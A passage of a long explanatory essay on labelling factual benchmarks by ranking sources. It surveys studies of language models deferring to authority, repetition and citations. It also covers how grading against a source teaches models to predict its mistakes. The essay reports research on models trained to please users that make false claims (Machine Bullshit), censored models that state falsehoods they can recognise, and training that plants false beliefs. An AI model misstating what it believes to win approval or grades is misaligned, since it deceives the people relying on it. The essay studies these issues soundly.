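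No ranking of factual sources can settle claims that include a value judgement. One such claim is "The research in Wuhan was too dangerous to justify". Two people could agree on all the relevant facts, including what the scientists did and how likely an accident was, and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable for better vaccines or earlier warnings of new diseases. The WHO estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people, so one person might want to ban such research even if there was only a 5% chance that it caused the pandemic. Another might accept the risk and demand safer laboratories. A test builder can test the factual parts separately, but if she labels the whole claim with an agency's verdict, she is grading models on whether they share the agency's values.

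### How far do fact-checkers agree?

Putting fact-checkers at the top would be safer if they nearly always reached the same verdict. Two studies seem to give opposite answers. Lim (2018), in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had received a rating from both. To measure agreement on those, she used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

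$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lim's kappa was 0.52, which is low for a measurement in social science. The two outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true".

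*"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site known for investigating rumours. Both sites had checked 749 of the same claims, and they gave the same rating to about 70% of them. After the researchers adjusted for small differences, such as different rating scales or a focus on different parts of a claim, only one of the 749 pairs of ratings conflicted.

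The results differ partly because the researchers counted disagreement differently. If two outlets agreed on 70% of statements and chance would have produced 37.5% agreement, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.52. The raw agreement in the two studies may therefore have been similar. Lim kept the differences between neighbouring ratings, while Lee and colleagues treated most of them as minor. The material also differed. Lim studied politicians' statements, which often combine a correct number with a misleading implication, whereas many of the rumours Snopes checks are plainly false.

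For a test that uses only clear true and false verdicts, the study by Lee and colleagues is more relevant and fairly reassuring. Lim's study is a better guide to labels for half-truths. Neither study measures accuracy, since two outlets that consult the same experts can make the same mistake. Because the outlets in Lim's study seldom checked the same statements, a ranking of fact-checkers would rarely work as intended. Most labels would come from whichever outlet had checked the statement, however low it ranked.

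### Where the wrong labels collect

The best defence of the rule is that disputes like this one are rare in ordinary tests. Sources agree about the boiling point of water and the capital of Peru, so any ranking of them gives the same label. When sources disagree, a test builder has to stop investigating at some point, because she could spend months on the origin of COVID-19 and still not know the answer.

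The tie-break rarely acts on such tests, but the few claims where the sources disagree can still account for most of the wrong labels. In the earlier example of one source that is right 90% of the time and three independent ones that are right 80% of the time, the top source is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and at least one of the others disagrees with it on 99 of those.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its sources agree on 900. If 1% of the labels on those 900 are wrong and 30% of the labels on the other 100 are wrong, the test has 9 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. About 96% of the labels are correct overall, but more than three-quarters of the errors are on the 100 questions where the sources disagree.

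On the 100 disputed questions, a model that copied the top source would be marked correct on 30 more than a model that gave the true answers. That is a gap of three points on the whole test, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on *SimpleQA Verified*. On a test of mostly disputed claims, the gap could approach 30 points.

The builder has to stop investigating at some point, but she can do so without adopting the top source's answer. She can label the claim uncertain, assign it a probability or remove it from the test. To know which claims need this, she has to check the second and third sources, which takes time on all 1,000 questions, including the 900 where it changes nothing.

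## Do language models already favour authoritative sources?

Language models already treat some sources differently from others. In experiments published in 2026, they sided with governments over newspapers and with newspapers over private individuals. A wrong answer also misled them more often when an expert had endorsed it. A sensible reader would do some of the same, so not all of these results show authority bias.

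### Conflicting facts about invented people

A model might side with a government agency on a real question because it already knows that the agency is right. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented people, buildings and events. Each of its 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts consists of two tables that describe the same subject but differ in one detail, such as a person's nationality. One table might come from the civil registry of an invented town and the other from an invented social media user. The model has to choose between the two details, A and B.

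They measured how far the model's probability for answer A moved when they named the sources:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

Suppose a model gives A a 50% probability when neither table has a source, and 65% when A comes from a registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any existing preference for one nationality over the other. Every pair also appeared in both orders, because models can favour an answer just for its position.

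The 13 models, all with downloadable weights, had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. All of them favoured a table with a source over a table marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both governments and newspapers over both private people and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

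This order alone isn't evidence of authority bias, because the source was the only evidence the models had. Suppose a registry is right 90% of the time and a social media user 70%. If they disagree and one of them must be right, the probability that it is the registry is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

A model that moved from 50% to 79% would be trusting the registry exactly as much as it deserved. Nobody can say how reliable an invented registry is, so the experiment can't show that a model trusted it too much.

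It did reveal a different fault. In one version, the models could also choose "Can't be answered", the right response to two conflicting tables without sources, but seven of the 13 gave that option a probability below 5%.

### Saying it twice

The order was also easy to change. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways, and measured how much each version changed the models' preference between the two sources.

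| How the social media claim appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government source, even if both copies came from the same user. The models still favoured the government source when a single table named two users.

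With the accuracies assumed above, a second independent user would be real evidence, lowering the registry's chance of being right from 79% to 62%. But the first two versions in the table contain the same information, so they should have had the same effect, and a second copy from the same user should have had none. The models were wrong on both counts, however reliable the sources are. This error also means that a network of sites copying one another can overcome a model's preference for official sources.

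Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained one model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When a government table conflicted with repeated text that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept most of its preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. They tested this on only one small model, and the repeated tables were identical copies. Real propaganda sites can reword a claim each time, which may be harder to train against.

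### When an expert endorses the wrong answer

A model may be able to work out the answer to an exam question without relying on a source. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added one line saying that someone thought the answer was, say, B. In medicine, that person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

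The effect of rank was clearest for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on a set of medical exam questions called MedQA. Without a hint, it got 54.3% right. With hints, it scored as follows:

| Person giving the hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

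A wrong hint from a physician lowered the model's score by almost 36 points, while the same hint from a first-year student lowered it by two. The model also became more confident after the physician's wrong hints.

In the first column, DeepSeek's model did worse with a student's correct hint than with no hint. Two of Google's Gemma models did the same on these questions. The models may treat a beginner's support for an answer as a sign that it is wrong, but then the student's wrong hints should have helped DeepSeek's model, and they didn't.

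The pattern across the 11 models is less regular. Qwen-2.5-14B did better at algebra with wrong hints than with no hints, whoever gave them. Mammen and colleagues also read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting the model write anything, so models built to reason step by step seem to have had no chance to do so. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, got only 23% of the algebra questions right without a hint, about what guessing would achieve. The study is good evidence that titles sway a model's first reaction, but weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

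Time to think doesn't always help, though. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Illusions of Confidence?*, 2026) took facts that a model had given correctly 30 times out of 30, then showed it misleading text from a weak, middling or strong source. The strong sources were academic papers and famous news outlets. Accuracy fell further with middling and strong sources than with weak ones.

Accuracy fell most on facts whose surrounding subject the model knew poorly. One Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 99% to 75% on the 35% of facts whose surrounding subject it knew least. Its accuracy fell to 59% when it reasoned before answering, but recovered to 84% when Xu and colleagues asked it to reconsider an answer it had already given.

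The same tendency appears in ordinary conversation and in several languages. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models objected less to statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend.

### Experts against other AI systems

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared how human experts and other AI systems influence language models' answers. They gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions along with the supposed answers of up to nine experts, friends or other language models. Each group was unanimous and was right half the time. The table shows how often the models followed a group of nine when it was wrong.

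| Task | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Without advice, the four models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Wrong advice from other language models therefore raised the error rate by about five points, and wrong advice from experts raised it by about 25 points. Friends had about as much influence as language models, so the experts' greater influence came from the label "expert" rather than from being human.

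In a second experiment, one expert and one language model disagreed. The tested models seldom changed their original answers, but on the reading questions, 91% of the changes they did make were towards the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, only 40% were towards the friend.

Following experts who turn out to be wrong can still be reasonable. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer and takes each expert to be right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If nine experts all disagree with it, the odds are about 230 to 1 that they are right:

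$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^9 \Big/ \frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 228$$

By that standard, the models deferred too little. Each question came in a separate prompt, so the models had no evidence that the advice was worthless on average. There may also have been reason to doubt that anyone had asked nine experts.

The low weight on other language models is harder to justify. The four models answered 88% to 96% of the reading and reasoning questions correctly on their own, so a similar model would have been a good adviser. But language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among nine of them may be little better evidence than one model's answer.

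### What a citation does

A citation is a more common sign of authority than a panel of nine experts. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached citations to 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Pairing true and false claims with real and fabricated citations produced 220,564 prompts. Three small models answered all of them, and four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered a sample of 15,000.

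Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B got about 21% of true claims wrong without a citation and 44% with a fabricated one. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points.

Khurana and colleagues attribute this to pressure from authority, but the citations supported the claims, so a model that deferred to them would have accepted more true claims and made fewer errors. For Llama, Claude and GPT, fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by up to 14 points. These three models were apparently more likely to reject any claim with a made-up reference, which looks more like suspicion than deference. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, as if the citations were only a distraction. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate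 on false claims hardly changed.

Some of the effect may come from the test's design. The general-knowledge claims had no academic references, so the researchers borrowed "real" citations for them from papers and cases in other fields. Across the whole test, half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A reader would have good reason to be suspicious of a medical paper cited for a fact about a film. Error rates for true claims with fabricated citations were highest in general knowledge, at 35% to 77%, while legal claims were much less affected.

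The judge was also a small model, Qwen3-8B, which could not look up whether a source existed. Khurana and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on 1,500 answers and report a kappa of 0.83, which is good agreement. The judge might still have marked some answers wrong for repeating an invented reference, even when they assessed the claim correctly. Khurana and colleagues also state that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but their own figures show that Gemma 3 4B got 24% of those claims wrong and 42% of false claims with no citation.

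The publication's prestige made almost no difference to error rates. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 journals and other outlets into four tiers, and error rates differed between tiers by at most 3.7 points, in no consistent order.

Models do favour prestigious publications when they compare them side by side. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of articles with the same content but different sources. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers. Their preferences also depended on the subject. When recommending readings for a seminar, models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. A fixed source ranking would have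 given the journal the same place for both topics.

These results fit together fairly well. In the citation experiment, each prompt contained one publication and a claim the model could often judge for itself, so journal quality had little influence. Khan and colleagues gave their models two sources and no other basis for choosing between them. Rank had a large effect in the medical exams even with one endorser, but a first-year student and a physician differ much more than two journals do. Models seem to respond mainly to what kind of speaker makes a claim and whether the claim has a citation. Finer differences in prestige matter mostly when the model has to choose between sources.

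### Choosing the worse item

The clearest sign of bias would be a model choosing a worse item because of its source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers first compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the search results. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. For example, all 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop.

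They then paired items where one met an extra requirement, and counted the cases in which the model selected exactly one of the two. If the worse item came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it tended to avoid, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the websites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When the model had no clear preference between the websites, it chose the worse item 19% of the time.

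These choices were about shopping and search results, not about whether claims were true. A website's name may also provide useful information missing from the search results, such as whether a hotel's description is likely to be accurate. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information weakened the preference, which gives this explanation some support. But a customer who asked for five things and got four because of the website's name is still poorly served.

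### Names against track records

A better test of authority bias is an experiment that shows the model how reliable each speaker has been. Bo, Mok and Anderson ran one in mid-2024 with eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). They first asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for each of 27 tasks. Every model rated the expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

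The models then saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models had to bet $100 on which would do better next time. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and about 70% of the time in two of them. A model's statements about authority can therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues also found that models sometimes named one source as more credible and then sided with the other.

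Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average gap in stated trust had almost disappeared, and the models were much better at betting on the more accurate predictor, whether it was a human or an algorithm. They still slightly favoured algorithms when betting, but the effect was borderline significant.

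This is the most encouraging result for anyone worried about authority bias, and it comes from the most capable models in any of these studies that reported such a comparison. But it shows only that these models can use a source's track record when they are given one. In ordinary use, a model rarely sees ten of a source's earlier verdicts next to a new claim, so it has to rely on what it learned about the source in training.

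## What does grading against ranked sources teach a model?

Developers use tests to shape models as well as to measure them. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Even a developer who never trains on a test may build ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best. In either case, a wrong label pushes the developer's models towards the wrong answer.

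### Two ways to get good marks

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and it takes the actions whose predicted video people would approve of. But a thief could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video, the system may have first predicted the swap or tampering, so the researchers want to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

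People would train the reporter on cases where they were sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter could do well. A "direct translator" puts into words what the system has worked out. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. The two get the same score if people make no mistakes in labelling, but the human simulator scores higher if they make any, because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues write that the labels would therefore need to be free of systematic error.

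The same problem arises when the labels come from a top-ranked source. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false claims and its top source is wrong on 50 of them. One model always gives the true answer, and another always predicts the source's verdict.

| Model | Marks where the source is right | Marks where the source is wrong | Score | Answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 950 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
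| Source-predicting | 950 | 50 | 100% | 95% |

A less knowledgeable model can raise its score to 95% by learning more about the world, but to gain the last five points it has to learn the source's mistakes.

Grading probabilities instead of verdicts leaves the incentive in place. A common method penalizes a stated probability $q$ by its squared distance from the label $y$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

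$$\text{penalty} = (q - y)^2$$

The model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the probability that the claim agrees with the source. Suppose a model is 99% sure that a claim is true but can predict that it contradicts the source. The model gets a penalty of 0.98 if it answers 0.99 and no penalty if it answers 0. This training makes a model well calibrated about the source, which is the same as being calibrated about the world only if the source is always right.

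A model can copy mistakes on new claims only if it can predict them. An annotator's random slips are hard to predict, but the model may have read an agency's mistake on a public website during training.

### Lying or believing it

The source-predicting model isn't truthful on the 50 claims that the source gets wrong. Whether it is honest depends on what it believes. It is dishonest if it believes the right answer but states the wrong one, and honest if training has changed its beliefs so that it now believes the wrong answer. Researchers have produced both results, though not with ranked sources.

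In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants trained to satisfy users. They told each assistant whether a product had a feature the user wanted, or left this unknown. When told that the feature was absent, one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% afterward. When the information was missing, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Using separate questions to measure the models' beliefs, Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the facts but, for the most part, no more confused about them.

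Political censorship comes closer to deferring to an official source. Chinese developers train their models to censor sensitive topics like the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models often made false statements about these topics but occasionally answered correctly. When the researchers asked them to check their own responses, the models recognised falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Several techniques drew out more of the truth, but none removed every falsehood. The 90 test questions came from those the models answered worst, so the study doesn't show how often the models censor. The reference facts came from another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a further model checked them.

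A model may therefore keep the right answer even after training to give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. From the models' internal activity, they could recover most of the difference between the truthful and untruthful settings. But these models still had to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, so their training encouraged them to keep track of the truth. Training a model to always match its top source does less to encourage a separate record of where that source is wrong.

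Training can also change what a model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 documents for each of several false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. The models generally acted on the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it when another model argued against it. Belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, was less robust.

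Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents rather than with grades, but a developer might do both by training a model on an agency's publications and then rewarding it for agreeing with them. An honesty test like MASK could then detect a model that repeats the agency's mistakes without believing them, but not one that believes them.

### Experiments with bad labels

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model against a fixed ranking of sources and then measures its truthfulness. The closest is *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a small model on questions about them. The training data also included statements from two invented sources about who each alias stood for. One source's statements always matched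 the answers to the questions, and the other's never did. When the researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, it learned more from the reliable one. The effect was small but consistent, and it was greater in larger models.

In another version, the better source was sometimes wrong. If it was right often enough, the model absorbed its wrong statements more than the other source's correct ones, even though the answers in the training data contradicted those wrong statements. If the top-source rule set the labels, they would never contradict the top source, even if it was wrong on one claim in 20.

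Other studies tested how well training withstands grading errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of its answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored on average within one percentage point of one trained without errors, although the margin of error allowed a larger loss. If $A$ is the push that correct grading would give the model and $p$ is the chance of a reversal, the average push is

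$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

When 20% of labels are wrong, the model still gets 60% of the correct push. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, which they note doesn't represent a grader's persistent blind spots. When a source is wrong about a claim, its label is wrong every time, so $p$ is 1 for that claim and the push is always $-A$, towards the wrong answer.

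*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to exploit a grading error that depends on some property of its response, but not a random one. In the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), random errors and systematic rejection of correct answers, for example because they were in English, slowed training but had little effect on the final results. Systematically accepting wrong answers, such as any that contained a certain keyword, made performance level off or collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind and reports that the damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

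A wrong true-or-false label rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one, so it includes the more harmful kind of error. But a keyword works on every question, while a source's mistake about one virus may not help a model predict its mistake about another. A collapse seems unlikely if the source is wrong on only 5% of claims. More likely, the model would be accurate on most subjects and repeat the source's mistakes on the rest.

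Research on weak supervisors suggests that a capable model won't automatically copy every wrong label. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, outperformed its supervisor and closed a substantial part of the gap in ability between them. One explanation is that training stopped before the stronger model had fully learned the weaker one's errors. Models trained this way can still inherit mistakes, but *Trust Functions* (2026) nearly eliminated the resulting loss by using only the labels that a filter classified as trustworthy. These results are less reassuring about official sources, because a model can read and memorize their mistakes.

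### When the textbooks are out of date

Copying the record does more harm when a model can find out things that aren't in it. Computer scientists had long studied 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. A similar problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and takes about $n^3$ steps. After failing for decades to lower either exponent, researchers adopted the working assumptions that neither could be lowered, and used them to argue that many other problems were hard.

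Both assumptions turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave methods that take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP. The practical gain is tiny, but the assumptions ruled out any such improvement. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent alone would reduce the number of steps by about 1%, because $1{,}000{,}000^{0.0008} \approx 1.011$.

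Claude found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic methods that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve the problem, without human input during the session. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, simplified and extended the result. Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

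Suppose a test ranks textbooks first and includes the claim "3SUM can be solved in $n^c$ steps for some $c$ below 2". A grader who treated the old assumption that this is impossible as fact would label the claim false, while one who noticed that it was only an assumption would label the claim uncertain. Both would mark down a model that answered "true" and supplied a proof. In September 2026, "uncertain" was a reasonable label, and a model that guessed "true" without a proof deserved little credit. By the end of October that label was wrong, but a test builder who ranked textbooks above new papers would have kept it until new editions came out.

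One such discovery can make many labels wrong at once. The new algorithm also sped up tasks such as comparing RNA structures, because researchers had already shown how to turn a faster method for one problem into faster methods for others. If a developer had used the old labels as rewards, training would have penalized correct answers about all these problems.

### Mistakes in expert answer keys

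Answer keys can be wrong from the start, even when experts write them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), contains 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions and found that published research conflicted with about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later estimated an error rate of 18% from its own check.

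FutureHouse's check also relied on a ranking, since it gave published papers priority over the specialist who wrote the question. Some of those papers may be wrong, but even the lower estimate is far above the error rates reported in the TruthfulQA and SimpleQA papers.

The way the exam's builders chose questions probably contributed. Like the builders of *SimpleQA Verified*, they favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which tends to keep those with wrong keys. Suppose specialists write wrong answers to 5% of their questions, and a model correctly answers 80% of the rest. If the builders keep only the questions on which the model disagrees with the key, the share of wrong answers becomes

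$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 0.21$$

If 18% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%. A much higher score would suggest that a model had seen the key or learned to predict the question writers' mistakes.

Errors in an answer key can also hold back the systems that learn from it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers tests in which a system decides which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Leading language models gained ten points as researchers corrected the test's labels over several rounds. Older systems gained barely one point in the only round for which the paper reports their gain. The researchers then used a leading model to correct the older systems' training labels and retrained three of those systems, changing nothing else. The three systems scored several points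 higher on separate test sets. Bad training labels were part of the reason the older systems had scored 79% to 83% for about a decade.

### When a slow reference is still safer

Defenders of ranked sources can reply that 3SUM is an unusual case. A proof checker could confirm that the model was right, but no program can check in the same way whether a drug is safe or where a virus came from. Language models also still make confident mistakes. If a health agency is more accurate than a model, a developer who stopped correcting the model for disagreeing with the agency would mostly preserve errors.

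Relying on the model's own sense of what is true also has serious problems. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for drawing out that sense without labels. In one test, they added a line to maths problems stating that a professor had given a certain answer, which was randomly right or wrong. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. This fits the deference to authority that other papers, including *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), have measured. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

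The methods were also too confident about political opinions, which have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods where they had no labels to check the results against. The models were fairly small versions of Llama 3.1 that answered without reasoning first, so newer models may do better.

Whether a model should learn from a source therefore depends on which of them is more accurate. Suppose again that the source is wrong on 50 of 1,000 true-or-false claims, and that the model makes its mistakes independently of the source's. The table shows what would happen if training made the model agree with the source on every claim.

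| Model's error rate before training | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 45 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 |

Grading against the source improves the weakest model and makes the strongest one worse. It may also improve a model's answers in medicine while making the same model worse in theoretical computer science. A developer can't tell whether grading will help or harm the model in a given field from how often the model agrees with the source. To find out, she needs some claims whose answers she has established independently of the source.

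To reduce the damage from imperfect labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, using an AI critic to point out how those people might be mistaken, and rechecking or discarding labels with an unusually large influence on training. In the earlier example of a test with 1,000 questions and 39 wrong labels, 30 of the wrong labels were on 100 questions where the sources disagreed. Leaving those 100 questions out of training would reduce the advantage of predicting the source from 3.9 points to 1, because the nine wrong labels on questions where the sources agreed would remain.

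## What could a test use instead of a fixed ranking?

A test builder can check some claims herself, without relying on a source. For example, Claude's proof about 3SUM passed a proof checker, even though researchers had long assumed the opposite of its conclusion. For other claims she has to combine sources, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in who decides how much weight each source gets.

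### Checking the claim directly

A grader can run a program to see whether it works, redo a calculation, or work out a price rise from the published index. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which helps when a model can answer questions that its graders can't. Evans and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Scientists can check any one of its predictions with a laboratory experiment.

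Direct checks have gaps too. A program with a bug that affects one input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time, since $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$. A proof checker confirms a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means the same as the original claim. In the proof checker Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a false claim into a provable one. A grader who calculates inflation from an official index still relies on the people who collected the prices, as Argentina's experience shows.

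A grader can also check forecasts directly, by waiting for the outcome. Nobody knows in March whether inflation will exceed 3% in June, so a model can't have memorised the answer and the test's builder can't have copied it from a mistaken source. The builder has to state in advance which figures will settle the question. She should also avoid replacing a hard question with an easier one about institutions. "Will the WHO call the virus airborne by December?" will have a clear answer, but it tests whether a model can predict what the WHO will say rather than whether it knows how the virus spreads.

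### Adjusting a source's rating to the claim

A test builder could rate sources the way GRADE rates studies. Each source would start with a rating based on its type. A grader would then raise or lower that rating after looking at the evidence for the particular claim, and write down the reason for each change.

The CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism might start at "high" because it is the statement of a national health agency. A grader could lower it one level because the agency changed its verdict without new evidence, and another because the agency dismissed large studies just for being observational. At "low", the page would no longer outweigh the health agencies and paediatricians who cite those studies. A grader might also lower the WHO's denial of airborne spread by one level, because contact tracers would have missed most airborne cases. That would have been enough to change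 the label on airborne spread from "false" to "uncertain".

This method depends on the grader's judgement, and a determined grader can find a reason for almost any adjustment. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test of GRADE, even professional reviewers did little better than chance at predicting which estimates would last.

Publishing the reasons lets other people challenge them. Evans and colleagues would let an AI system's developers present evidence for a disputed statement, mark many rulings as provisional, and keep re-evaluating them even if nobody repeats the statement. If a penalised statement later turned out to be true, the evaluators could cancel the penalty. Appeals alone would leave a bias, because a developer will contest a wrong label that lowers its model's score but has no reason to report one that raises it. The test's builder therefore also needs to recheck labels that nobody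 has complained about.

The work takes a lot of time. On a test with 100 disputed claims, two graders who each spend an hour on every claim will need 200 hours in total.

### Learning reliability from the sources' own answers

A builder with many sources and many claims can estimate how reliable each source is, even if she doesn't know any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, which contain mistakes that nobody can check against the truth. It works as follows:

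1. Guess whether each claim is true, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each source's accuracy from how often it matches those guesses.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to the more accurate sources, and record how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose sources A, B and C each judge 400 claims, about half of which are true. For simplicity, suppose also that each source is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. The full method estimates the error rates for true and false claims separately.

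| Verdicts | Claims |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 229 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 31 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 61 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 79 |

If we treat the majority answer as correct, A is right 92% of the time, B 85% and C 80%. The logarithmic weights for independent sources then give odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of B and C on the 31 claims where they both oppose A. But B and C disagree with each other far more often than either disagrees with A, so their estimated accuracy falls as the calculation continues. By the fifth round, A is slightly more likely to be right on those claims. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", eventually settles on estimates of 95% for A, 80% for B and 75% for C.

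A now outweighs B and C combined, so the labels are the same as under the top-source rule with A at the top. But the builder has learned the order from the data instead of from the sources' reputations. She also knows that A has only about a 61% chance of being right on the 31 claims, so she can label those uncertain.

### When sources copy one another

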